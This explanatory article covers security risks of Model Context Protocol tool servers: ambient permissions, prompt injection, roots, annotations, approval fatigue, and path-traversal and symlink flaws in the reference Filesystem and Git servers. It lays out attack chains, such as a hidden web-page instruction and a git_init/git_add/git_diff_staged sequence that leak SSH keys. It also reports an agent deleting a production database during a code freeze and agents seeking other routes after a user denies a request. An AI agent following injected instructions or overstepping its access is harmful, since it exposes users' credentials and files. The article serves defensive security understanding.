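# Model Context Protocol tool servers and the security risks of unconstrained filesystem and network access

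## What an MCP server is and whose permissions it runs with

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to other programs. A language model only produces text, so the application running it has to pass tasks such as reading a file, querying a database or posting a message to other software. MCP defines the format of the requests and responses between the application and that software, which is called an MCP server. An AI agent is a model that an application runs in a loop with access to such tools.

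Many MCP servers are ordinary programs that run on the user's computer with the user's permissions. A server meant only to download web pages can usually also read the user's private keys, and nothing in the protocol prevents this.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published MCP on 25 November 2024. Two of its engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, created the protocol. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explained that every new data source needed its own custom connector, and that one shared protocol could replace them all. The release included software development kits (SDKs, libraries that handle the protocol for programmers), ready-made servers for services such as GitHub, Slack and Postgres, and support for local servers in the Claude Desktop application. In *25th November 2024*, a blog entry from launch day, the programmer Simon Willison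 (2024) described local servers as "processes that the app runs" and then talks to. Local servers came first, and Anthropic promised toolkits for remote servers later.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. By then ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code all supported MCP, and there were more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million SDK downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). The maintainers released the current version of the specification on 28 July 2026, and their announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports "close to half-a-billion downloads a month". Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published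 the same day, more cautiously gives a figure of over 400 million, four times the rate at the start of the year. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of people who run servers, since automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly, but the growth is hard to dispute. In May 2026 the US National Security Agency wrote in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that the protocol's spread "has outpaced the development of its security model".

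### Hosts, clients and servers

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the protocol with a small task in which most of the problems with local servers can arise. A developer asks a coding assistant to document a software project. The assistant has two servers. The filesystem server reads the source code and saves the finished text, and the fetch server downloads web pages so that the assistant can look up the libraries the code uses.

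The coding assistant is the MCP host, the application in which the developer works. It exchanges text with the model and keeps the whole conversation. For each server, the host creates an MCP client, a component that maintains the connection to that server only. The documentation task therefore involves one host, two clients and two servers.

The Model Context Protocol specification's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for security policy and user consent. Under its isolation principle, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. This isolation protects only the messages that pass through the protocol. The fetch server never receives what the filesystem server sends to the host, but if both run under the developer's account, the fetch server can open the same files directly from the disk.

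### One tool call, step by step

When the assistant starts, each client requests a list of tools from its server. The server returns an entry for each tool, with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. In the documentation task, the filesystem server offers `read-file` and `write-file`, and the fetch server offers `web-fetch`. The host places these entries in the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next output, along with the developer's request.

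The model's first output is then probably a request to use a tool and not an answer. It contains the name of a tool and a value for each argument. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on this mechanism, the term is "model-controlled": the model can discover and call tools on the strength of the user's prompt and whatever else is in its context. The developer named a project folder, but it is the model that fills in the path of each file. The client turns the output into a message in JSON-RPC, a simple convention by which one program calls a function in another by sending it a short piece of structured text:

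```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read-file",
    "arguments": { "path": "/home/dev/parser/main.py" }
  }
}
```

A real request also carries metadata, such as the protocol version. The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request.

The server's code takes the path from the message and asks the operating system to open the file. The operating system checks whether the account running the server process may read it. This check is the same whether the path came from the developer, the model or a stranger whose text the model has just read. The server then returns the file's contents as text in a result with the same `id`, and the host adds that text to the model's context.

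If the call fails, for example because the file does not exist, the server returns a result with an error flag. The specification advises clients to pass the error to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again. An agent that guesses a wrong path can therefore easily try another.

The model then requests more source files, then a web page about a library, and finally calls `write-file` to save a README in the project folder. Bühler and colleagues write that the loop ends when the model gives a final answer or when the host cuts it off, for instance after too many calls. The specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call. How well this safeguard works depends on how much the approval prompt shows.

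The model only generates text. The client forwards that text to the server, and the server accesses the disk or the network. So the permissions that matter for the safety of a tool call are those of the server process.

### Local servers and remote servers

A server's permissions depend on where it runs, which usually corresponds to how it connects. The specification defines two standard transports, or ways of carrying messages.

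With the first, stdio (short for standard input and output), the client launches the server as a subprocess on the same machine. It writes each message as one line of text to the server's input and reads the replies, also one per line, from the server's output, using the same channels as any command-line program. Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client should restart a server that exits unexpectedly, and should shut one down by closing its input, then forcing it to stop if it keeps running. The server therefore runs entirely inside the user's login session, as a child process of the host application.

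The other transport is Streamable HTTP (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The client sends each message as a web request to a single address, and the server replies with a JSON object or a stream of events. A company can run one such server for thousands of customers, whereas a stdio server typically serves a single client.

A remote server runs on its operator's computers, under the operator's account. It receives the arguments the client sends and may hold a token that lets it act in the user's GitHub or Slack account, which can be a serious risk, but it cannot open files on the developer's laptop. A local server can open those files because it runs somebody else's code on the developer's own machine.

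A server that uses HTTP can also run locally, listening for requests on the laptop itself, in which case other programs on the machine may be able to reach it. For this reason, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends stdio for local servers. Using stdio limits who can send the server commands, but it doesn't limit what the server can do once it is running.

### Ambient permissions

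Installing a local server takes a few lines in a configuration file. In the Model Context Protocol project's guide to its filesystem server, written for Claude Desktop, the user enters a command, a package name and the directories that the server may use, such as the Desktop and Downloads folders. The command downloads and runs the package, and one of its options skips the installation prompt. From then on, the host starts the server whenever the host itself starts. The guide warns that the server "runs with your user account permissions" and can do anything with files that the user could do by hand. The list of directories is an instruction to the server's own code, and the operating system does not enforce it.

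This is because operating systems assign rights to accounts, and a new process normally belongs to the account of the process that launched it. The developer starts the coding assistant, the assistant starts the server, and both run under the developer's account. A server's ambient permissions are what it may do because of the account it runs under, regardless of what its task requires. A server that converts dates has the same ambient permissions as one that manages files.

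On a developer's laptop they cover a great deal:

- SSH keys, the files that log the developer in to other machines and often to code-hosting services. They sit in a folder in the home directory.
- Credentials for cloud providers, which command-line tools commonly store in files nearby. Whoever holds them may be able to read a company's stored data or start and delete its machines.
- API keys in project folders, and sometimes in the host's own configuration. The guide's troubleshooting example passes a search service's key to a server in just this way.
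- Browser data, including history and the cookies that keep the developer logged in to websites. A stolen cookie can sometimes do the work of a password.
- The network as the laptop sees it. Besides the public internet this takes in databases and test servers that accept connections only from the laptop itself, other devices on the home or office network and, over a company VPN, internal services that outsiders cannot reach.

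Anthropic's *Deploying enterprise-grade MCP servers with desktop extensions* recommends desktop extensions, which are packages that install local servers, to companies because they work inside the corporate network without new firewall rules and use the user's existing single sign-on and browser sessions. This is convenient, but it also means that a server inherits logins nobody deliberately gave it.

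An MCP server on a personal laptop cannot freely alter the operating system or read other users' files. The laptop's main account is usually an administrator's, but the programs it starts run without full administrator rights until the user approves a request for them. macOS also asks for consent before an application first opens certain folders, and browsers encrypt part of what they store. But nearly everything worth stealing on the laptop belongs to one account, and these measures protect only parts of it.

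A host can instead launch a server inside a sandbox, an enforced boundary around the files and connections the server can use. The maintainers' security guidance recommends doing so with minimal default privileges, but does not require it. The NSA quotes the project's own documentation as stating that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and Bühler and colleagues found that many servers run with no isolation in practice. An older feature, roots, let a client name the folders in which a server should work but did not enforce that limit, and the maintainers deprecated it in July 2026.

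### Prompt injection

Broad permissions are more dangerous because people other than the developer can steer the agent through prompt injection. This means hiding instructions in content that the agent will read, so that the model follows them as if the user had given them. In the documentation task, the agent downloads a page about a library. The page's author could add a paragraph, invisible in a browser, that tells AI assistants to open another file in the developer's home directory and include its contents in their next web request. If the model complies, the servers will carry out two valid tool calls with the developer's own permissions, even if neither server is malicious.

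When Willison named prompt injection in 2022, he compared it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and a carelessly written program pastes it into a query that the database executes. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by fixing the structure of the query before inserting the user's input, so that the database never reads the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this fix does not work for prompt injection. Natural language has no grammar that would let a parser tell commands from values, as SQL's does, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The model receives the developer's request, the tool descriptions and the downloaded page as one sequence of tokens.

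Developers can partly protect against prompt injection by trying to detect injected text, training the model to prioritize the user's instructions, or marking outside content as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that each method tries to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish" between them. It suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning something with authority that outsiders will sometimes manage to misuse.

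*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves the stronger claim that attacks cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same space without an enforced separation. The theorem does not show that attacks usually succeed, and better training may well make successful attacks rarer. But a low failure rate is much less reassuring than a guarantee when a server can read every file in an account.

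Some risk would remain even if a model could tell instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can reach a tool's arguments even when the agent obeys no outside instructions. The library's page might give a false address for the manual, and the agent would fetch it as part of its normal work. Harm can also occur without an attacker. Bühler and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent had access to the database, and some empty inputs had confused it.

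## What a tool declares and what its process can reach

A tool's name, description and argument schema make up what Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, call its declared contract. The model picks tools on the strength of the contract, and a user who approves a call sees at most the contract and the arguments. For `read-file` it could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "read-file",
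  "description": "Read a source file from the project",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

This schema requires `path` to be a string. The path of a private SSH key is also a string, so a request for the key fits the schema as well as a request for `main.py` does. Only the description mentions the project, and the protocol does not check the description against what the server's code does.

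The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs and implement access controls. Code inside the server process must therefore do both, but that process already has all the user's permissions, and a server that skips these checks still works with every client. A tool definition has no standard field for the directories the tool needs. Huang and colleagues suggest adding one, `fs_scope`, which a client could show to the user and then enforce.

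### When a tool exceeds its scope

Huang and colleagues use the term "filesystem capability laundering" for cases where calling a harmless-looking tool brings file access that the tool's contract does not cover.

The first set, Reach(*t*), contains everything an adversary can make the tool do. Let *t* be the tool, here `read-file`, and let *a* be the arguments of one call. E(*t*, *a*) is the set of effects of that call, each a pair of a file and a type of access. If the path is `/home/dev/parser/main.py`, the only pair is that file and "read". A(*t*) is the set of all arguments that an adversary could steer the agent into sending through the content the agent reads. The author of a library's web page can hide an instruction containing any path, so for `read-file` A(*t*) includes every path. Reach(*t*) is the union of E(*t*, *a*) over all *a* in A(*t*). If the server opens whatever path it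 receives, Reach(*t*) covers every file that the developer's account can read, but if it correctly refuses paths outside `/home/dev/parser`, Reach(*t*) covers only that folder.

The second set, B(*t*; *d*), contains the permissions that the contract and the deployment justify. The deployment *d* consists of the server's version, its launch configuration, the intended workspace and the initial state of the disk. If the developer launched the server with `/home/dev/parser` as its only directory, B(*t*; *d*) contains reads within that directory and reads of the libraries the server needs to run.

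The tool launders capability when

Reach(*t*) ⊈ B(*t*; *d*)

that is, when adversary-chosen arguments can touch at least one file outside the justified set. This is a property of the tool, and it holds whether or not anyone has attacked it. To prove a leak, Huang and colleagues also require an argument for which the tool reads a file outside B and returns its contents word for word, a test by which they confirmed most of their 150 vulnerable instances.

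Reach is usually much smaller than a process's ambient permissions. A date converter that takes no path has almost no reach into the filesystem, even though its process could open the SSH keys. The definition of reach applies to ordinary code that receives hostile arguments, and the threat model excludes servers whose code an attacker has altered. For a malicious server, ambient permissions are the better measure of danger.

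### A tool that may open any file

Now suppose the developer installs a general file tool whose description is "Read any file on this computer", and sets no directory limit. B(*t*; *d*) then includes every file the account can read. Reach(*t*) cannot exceed this set, so the tool doesn't violate its scope. Yet the hidden instruction on the library's page would still retrieve the SSH key.

So a tool can satisfy the definition and still be dangerous. The definition identifies a mismatch between what a tool is for and what it can do, which is useful because the server's developer can usually fix a mismatch. The general file tool has no bug to fix, so its user has to restrict the deployment or confine the process. If the user restricts the deployment to one directory and the code ignores the setting, the same program becomes a violation, even though its reach hasn't changed.

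This makes the result depend on how accurately the intended boundary is established, since a boundary that is too narrow turns legitimate access into a violation and one that is too wide hides real violations. Huang and colleagues treat launch settings, documented workspaces and existing path checks as strong evidence of the boundary, and tool names as weak evidence. The boundary is clear for `git_add` in Anthropic's Git server, which prepares files in a repository for the next commit and so should accept only files from that repository. Versions before a January 2026 fix also accepted files from elsewhere. A tool called `read_build_log` is harder to judge, since a build log could be almost anywhere. The researchers had a language model draft the boundaries for their tests and did not measure their accuracy.

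Checking tools one at a time can also miss problems that arise when they interact. One tool may write an attacker's text into a file that a second tool later reads, even though each tool stays inside its own boundary.

### Roots and their deprecation

A server can request a list of directories, called roots, and the client replies with addresses such as `file:///home/dev/parser`. Roots, like the directories named in a server's launch configuration, limit only a server whose code checks them. Older Model Context Protocol documentation stated that roots "define the boundaries of where servers can operate within the filesystem", so a developer could reasonably conclude that a server was unable to leave the folder.

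Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP clients* describes roots as a coordination mechanism and "not a security boundary". Under the specification, servers "SHOULD respect root boundaries" but are not required to enforce them, because servers run code that the client cannot control. The same page recommends roots for preventing accidents with trusted servers, and file permissions and sandboxing for security. The current specification likewise calls roots "informational guidance", but it still suggests a picker in which users select the files a server "should have access to". Users could easily mistake this selection for an enforced limit on access.

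In April 2026, *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) proposed retiring roots. Few clients implemented roots, few servers relied on them, and servers were free to ignore them. The maintainers adopted the proposal in the 28 July 2026 revision. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) advises against new implementations and recommends that existing ones switch to tool parameters, resource URIs (addresses that identify data a server offers) or server configuration. Roots will keep working for at least twelve months.

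Van Gent expects the change to improve security because roots give servers information about the user's filesystem that could help them leave the intended folders. This argument is weak for an unsandboxed local server, which can list the user's folders itself. The stronger argument is that a limit servers may ignore encourages false confidence.

Still, the deprecation removes a limit on what a server could reach if it checked every path against the roots, as the project's own filesystem server is meant to. The host could also update the list of roots when the user opened another project. Servers that never enforced roots lose only a false impression of protection. For those that did, how much protection remains depends on what replaces roots. The user sets the server's configuration before the agent reads any outside content, so the author of a web page cannot change it. The model, however,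 fills in the tool parameters. If `read-file` took a `project` argument and checked only that `path` lay inside it, an injected instruction could supply both. In the notation above, configuration belongs to *d* and parameters belong to *a*, which the adversary may control. A directory in the launch configuration can therefore replace a well-enforced root, but a directory in a tool parameter can do so only if the host or the server checks it against something fixed.

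### Tool annotations

A server can also attach annotations to a tool. A March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the four main ones: `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint`, `idempotentHint` (whether repeating a call is safe) and `openWorldHint` (whether the tool interacts with outside parties). If a server omits them, the client should assume that the tool can change or destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and communicates with the outside world.

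All four annotations are hints. A server's author can mark a tool as read-only when it deletes files, so clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Spahr-Summers questioned how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". The maintainers compromised by letting each client decide how much weight to give the hints. In practice, most clients treat installing a server as enough reason to trust it. The post says annotations "aren't enforcement" and recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data.

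Even an accurate annotation can lead to a bad decision. `read-file` changes nothing, so `readOnlyHint: true` is correct, and a client may skip confirmation for it. The client would then skip confirmation whether the tool reads `main.py` or the SSH key, because the hint describes the type of effect, not which files the tool can open.

### User approval

The specification recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the arguments before sending them. This can stop an attack, because a developer who asked for documentation and sees a request to read an SSH key can refuse it. But approval only determines whether the client sends the call, and doesn't change the permissions of the server process that handles it.

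Many hosts also ask for overly broad approval. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) found that assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor apply fairly detailed rules to their built-in tools but fall back on "Allow Once" or "Always Allow" for MCP tools. A developer who chooses "Always Allow" while the agent is reading source code also allows it to read credentials later without another prompt. Some hosts can limit such a rule to one project, but a search tool approved for that project can still search the whole home directory.

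Prompts may also omit a command's effect on files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of file damage by AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on files. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` permits whatever the script contains. The reports are not specific to MCP, and because they all involve damage, they don't measure how often prompts prevented it.

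People also stop reading permission prompts, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of the company's coding assistant approve 97% of permission prompts. This could mean that most commands are safe, so Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

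Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so the 13.6% may understate how careful developers are on their own machines. But the stakes were equally low throughout, so the decline over a session does suggest fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. It adds that agents look for another route when a user denies a request, so a single refusal may not prevent the action.

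Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier to review each call, and in August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the company's individual and team plans. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In a separate test, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had designed to find the classifier's weak points. Auto mode is probably better than a tired user, but both control only whether a call goes ahead. A call that is wrongly allowed still reaches a server with the developer's full permissions.

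### Official guidance for clients that launch local servers

The maintainers' security guidance covers an earlier decision, whether to run a server at all. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, proposed the consent rules in July 2025 because some clients offered one-click installation. An attacker could hide a harmful command in a server's configuration and share it as a link, and a client might run the command without showing it to the user. Visual Studio Code and Cursor already displayed a consent dialog. The guidance from Model Context Protocol now makes one mandatory for one-click configuration, and recommends further measures:

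| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Show the exact command, with all its arguments and without truncation | MUST |
| Identify it as a potentially dangerous operation that runs code on the user's system | MUST |
| Require explicit approval and let the user cancel | MUST |
| Highlight dangerous commands and warn about access to sensitive locations | SHOULD |
| Warn that the server runs with the client's privileges | SHOULD |
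| Run the server in a sandbox with minimal default privileges | SHOULD |
| Restrict its access to files, the network and other system resources | SHOULD |
| Let the user explicitly grant further privileges, such as access to a directory | SHOULD |

All the mandatory measures concern what the user sees and agrees to. The measures that would reduce what the process can do are only recommended, so a client can meet every MUST and still run each server with the developer's full permissions. The mandatory dialog also applies only to one-click configuration, so a developer who copies lines into a configuration file, as in the guide to the filesystem server, may never see one.

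The dialog helps against crude attacks, since a developer may well notice a command that deletes files or uploads a key. For the documentation task, though, it would show a package name and the path `/home/dev/parser`, which don't help the developer judge whether the package's code checks paths properly. Delimarsky acknowledges that users may approve malicious commands despite the warnings, and that attackers may disguise commands as legitimate ones.

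## Unconstrained filesystem access

On most local servers, only a check in the server's own code keeps a tool such as `read-file` inside the project folder. The check decides whether the path the model supplied leads outside the permitted directory. Path traversal means supplying a path that does lead outside but still passes the check. The oldest form uses `..`, which stands for the folder above, so `/data/proj/../../home/dev` starts in the project folder and ends in the developer's home directory.

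Some servers don't check file paths, and others have a check that a well-chosen path can defeat. Even a correct check fails if the attacker can choose the boundary it compares the path with. The MCP project publishes reference servers as examples for other developers, and the flaws that researchers found in two of them, the Filesystem server and the Git server, illustrate all three problems.

### Matching the first characters of a path

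Until July 2025 the Filesystem server compared paths as text and accepted any path that began with the same characters as a directory on its allowed list. If that directory was `/data/proj`, the check worked like this:

```js
const allowed = "/data/proj";

"/data/proj/main.py".startsWith(allowed)       // true, correctly
"/home/dev/.ssh/config".startsWith(allowed)    // false, correctly
"/data/proj-old/keys.txt".startsWith(allowed)  // true, but should be false
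```

The server removed any `..` before this text comparison, so using `..` to leave the project folder did not work. But the comparison ignored where a folder's name ends, so it also accepted `/data/proj-old`, a separate folder next to the project.

Beber reported the flaw described in *EscapeRoute* to Anthropic in March 2025, and it is now listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-53110. It let an agent list, read and write files in any neighboring folder whose name began with the allowed folder's name. An attacker did not have to guess that name, because the server has a tool that lists the allowed folders. In one of Beber's tests, Claude noticed that a folder it had just opened was not on that list and commented that this might be a "security vulnerability".

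The damage depends on which folders sit beside the project. Developers keep copies with names like `proj-old` and `proj-backup`, and an old copy may well contain forgotten credentials. This flaw alone did not expose folders with unrelated names, such as the one for SSH keys.

The remedy is to compare whole folder names:

```js
function isInside(dir, target) {
  const d = path.resolve(dir).split(path.sep).filter(Boolean);
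  const t = path.resolve(target).split(path.sep).filter(Boolean);
  return d.every((part, i) => part === t[i]);
}
```

Here `path.resolve` removes any `..`, and `split` cuts the path at each slash. The allowed directory becomes `data`, `proj`, while the other path becomes `data`, `proj-old`, `keys.txt`. The second parts differ, so the function returns false. For `/data/proj/main.py` both parts match, and anything after them is inside the project. Another MCP server, whose code Glama publishes in its server directory, gets the same result with a shorter check that accepts a path if it equals the allowed directory or begins with that directory plus a slash. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) advises users of the Filesystem server to upgrade to version 2025.7.1, which contains the fix.

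### Symbolic links

A symbolic link is a filesystem entry that holds the path of another file or folder. When a program opens the link, the operating system opens the target instead. If `/data/proj/notes` is a link to a private key, `isInside` accepts it because the link's own path is inside the project. Normalizing the path doesn't prevent this. Miggo, a security company, traced a flaw in the third-party server `fast-filesystem-mcp` to its use of `path.resolve()`, which removes `..` but does not follow links. A server has to get the target's real path from the operating system, which a Node.js program does with `realpath`.

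The Filesystem server did ask, but its error handling threw the answer away. This is CVE-2025-53109, and Beber reported it together with the prefix flaw. In simplified form, and with the corrected comparison already in place, the code looked like this:

```js
try {
  const real = await fs.realpath(requested);
  if (!isInside(allowed, real)) throw new Error("Access denied");
  return real;
} catch (error) {
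  // meant for new files that do not exist yet
  const parent = await fs.realpath(path.dirname(requested));
  if (!isInside(allowed, parent)) throw new Error("Access denied");
  return requested;
}
```

The `catch` block is meant for files that the agent is about to create. `realpath` fails on them because they do not exist yet, so the block checks the parent folder instead. But the block also catches the error that the code throws when it refuses a path. For the link in the example, `realpath` returns the key's true location, `isInside` correctly rejects it, and the code throws an error. The `catch` block then checks the folder that contains the link, `/data/proj`, which is permitted, and returns the link's own path. When the server opens that path, the operating system follows the link to the key. The fallback should run only when the file does not exist, and every other error should count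 as a refusal. Version 2025.7.1 also fixed this flaw, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025).

Beber combined the two flaws to reach `/etc/sudoers`, the file that determines who may run commands as an administrator. The demonstration assumed that the server was running as a privileged user. Under an ordinary account, the operating system would refuse the request.

Someone also has to place the link. Beber created it by hand with a shell command, which someone who controls only a web page cannot do, but there are indirect ways. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025), an article on the Go programming language's blog, mentions archives that contain a link, which appears on the disk when a program unpacks them. A September report from Openwall (2026), a host of security mailing lists, describes a similar escape in another file server and gives a synchronized folder as an example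 of how a link could get there. It also notes that the reference server now checks the real path of every entry when it goes through a folder and its subfolders.

### Between the check and the use

A server that checks the real path correctly can still open the wrong file. Checking a path and opening it are two operations, and the operating system looks the path up afresh each time:

1. The server resolves `/data/proj/notes.txt`, finds an ordinary file inside the project and accepts it.
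2. Another program replaces `notes.txt` with a link to the SSH key.
3. The server opens `/data/proj/notes.txt` and reads the key.

In a time-of-check to time-of-use race, an attacker changes a path after the server checks it but before the server opens the file. Viridis Security's *Security Report* (2026) describes one in a third-party file server written in Go. An attacker didn't need the race to exploit that server, because it compared only the text of the path, so a link already in the folder would have passed the check. Viridis Security recommends resolving links before the comparison, which blocks existing links but still allows the race for reads. Neil's example of vulnerable code resolves the links, checks the result and then opens the file, so an attacker can still change the path after the check.

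Viridis Security points out that the reference Filesystem server protects writes better than reads. The server creates a new file in a mode that fails if anything, including a link, already has that name. To change an existing file, it writes a temporary file and renames it into place, which replaces a link instead of writing through it. Neither technique protects reads.

A complete solution avoids using the path again after checking it. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* explains that when a program opens a file or folder, the operating system gives it a file descriptor, a handle that keeps referring to the same object even if someone renames or replaces the path. The program can open the allowed directory, then open each further part of the path relative to the handle it already holds, and refuse any step that leads outside. Go has included a type for this, `os.Root`, since version 1.24. The reference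 Filesystem server runs on Node.js, whose file interface lacks the `openat` family of system calls that this method needs. Neil warns that even `os.Root` remains vulnerable to races when it has to work through Node.js.

The race condition is the least urgent of these flaws for a developer with a personal laptop. To exploit it, an attacker needs a program that acts at the right moment, and a program already running under the developer's account can read the SSH key directly. The race matters more where an outsider can change only the project folder, for example when the folder is shared or when untrusted code runs in a container that can write to it.

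### Arguments that nobody checked

Most programmers use Git to record the history of their files. Git keeps that history in a repository, which usually belongs to one project folder. To save a new version, a user first stages the changed files, which copies their contents into Git's storage. A staged diff shows the text about to go into the new version, a commit saves that version, and a push sends it to another computer, often a code-hosting service.

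The option `--repository /data/proj` is meant to restrict the reference Git server to one repository. Each of the server's tools also takes a `repo_path` argument, which the model fills in. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by the security company Cyata, reports that the server opened whatever repository `repo_path` named without comparing it with the option. The agent could therefore access every other repository on the laptop. Cyata calls this flaw, CVE-2025-68145, a path validation bypass, although the server had no such validation. The fixed version resolves both paths, follows any links and refuses the call unless the requested path lies inside the configured repository, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025).

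That fix covered `repo_path` but not the other argument of `git_add`, the list of files to stage. The tool passed this list to the GitPython library, which accepted relative paths that used `..` to leave the repository. GitPython read the outside file and copied its contents into Git's storage. A call to `git_diff_staged` then returned the staged text to the agent. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) lists 2026.1.14 as the first safe version. That version stages files with Git's own command-line program, which rejects files from outside the repository.

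A server has to check every argument that influences a path, and some of these are hard to recognize. A third-party server called `mcp-architect` took a project identifier as an argument and attached it to the name of the storage folder. Huang and colleagues used this argument to write a test file outside that folder. They also confirmed cases in which the path was inside a document that the tool had to parse, such as a Word file or a 3D model. The protocol's TypeScript SDK has no ready-made function for keeping a path inside a directory, so the author of each Node.js server has to write one.

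### A correct check on the wrong boundary

The Git server also had a tool for creating repositories, `git_init`, which accepted any folder the server process could write to. This is CVE-2025-68143. If hidden text in a web page steered the agent, it could make three calls:

| Call | What the tool does | What the agent gets back |
|---|---|---|
| `git_init` on the SSH folder | Turns the folder into a repository | A confirmation |
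| `git_add` for a file in that folder | Copies the file into Git's storage | A confirmation |
| `git_diff_staged` on the same repository | Displays the staged text | The private key |

None of these operations looks harmful. Creating a repository or staging a file discloses nothing, and developers display staged changes, a read-only operation, many times a day. The only warning sign is the folder name in the arguments. An attentive user might notice `.ssh`, but probably not the folder where a cloud provider's tool keeps its credentials, and a user who has already chosen "Always Allow" for the Git tools would see no prompt.

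Even a perfect check in `git_add`, one that compared whole folder names, followed links and refused any file outside the repository, would have accepted the key, because the adversary had turned the SSH folder containing it into the repository one call earlier. In the notation of the previous section, the boundary has to come from the deployment *d*, but here it came from the arguments *a*. Huang and colleagues conclude that the server must check the repository's location against the user's configured workspace when it creates the repository.

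The maintainers removed `git_init` because they intend the server only for existing repositories. The later check of `repo_path` adds protection only if the user sets `--repository`, because otherwise the server has no configured path to compare it with.

The maintainers removed the `git_init` tool from mcp-server-git in September 2025, almost three months before they disclosed the flaw on 17 December. The official record, MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025), marks only versions before 2025.9.25 as affected. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1621* (2026) gives the same range, with 2025.7.1 as the last vulnerable release. The release list on piwheels' *mcp-server-git* dates version 2025.9.25 to 25 September 2025. Techzine, a technology news site, dates the removal and the other patches to the day of disclosure.

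Cyata's advice to install 2025.12.18 or later is still right because that release fixed the unchecked `repo_path`, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1623*. Between the two releases, the server could no longer create a repository in the SSH folder, but it could still open one that an attacker had created there with an older version. Upgrading does not delete such a repository. Cyata recommends looking for `.git` folders, where Git stores its data, in places that should not have them.

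### Harm from reading

Cyata's first report, in June 2025, covered the unchecked `repo_path` and the use of `git_init` to read files. Anthropic marked it "informative" the next day and reopened it in July, after Cyata added ways to destroy files and run code. Cyata doesn't give Anthropic's reasons, but the sequence suggests that Anthropic considered file reading alone a minor problem. In its summary, Cyata says the files enter the model's context with "no direct exfiltration".

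A file's contents can leave the machine even without a network tool. Unless the model runs locally, the host sends the contents to the model provider as part of the context in the next request. The host may also save the conversation to disk, and a company may log its employees' sessions centrally. A private key that has passed through these systems may not have been stolen, but the developer no longer knows how many copies exist or who can open them, so it is prudent to replace the key.

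Files can also leak more directly through a later commit. The model might copy part of a configuration file into the README it is writing. With the `git_add` flaw, staging puts a file's contents straight into Git's storage without passing them through the model. The next commit includes them, and the next push sends them to the code-hosting service. The developer may well run that push themselves, days later, with no reason to suspect a leak.

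### Harm from writing

An attacker who can write files can destroy or change them. Cyata found that `git_init` also let an agent remove a file, such as the list of keys allowed to log in to the machine. The agent could commit the file to one branch and then switch to a branch without it, which made Git remove the file from the folder. Git keeps a copy in its storage, so an owner who knows where to look can recover the file. A flaw in `git_diff`, CVE-2025-68144, let an agent overwrite a chosen file outright. Writing to a file can also lead to code execution if a program later runs the changed file, which depends on how tools combine.

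Unauthorized writes are harder to detect in tests than unauthorized reads. Leaked data appears in the server's response, but a write may leave no trace there, so a tester has to inspect the disk afterwards, as Huang and colleagues did for `mcp-architect`. They did not measure writes systematically, so their 150 confirmed instances give little idea of how many servers allow unauthorized writes.

Restricting where a server can write does not stop it from reading files elsewhere. If the Git server could read any file but write only inside the project, the attack through `git_init` would have failed, because Git has to create its storage in the SSH folder before it can stage anything there. That restriction would not have prevented the attack in CVE-2026-27735, in which the server reads a file outside the project and writes only to the project's own repository.

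## Unconstrained network access

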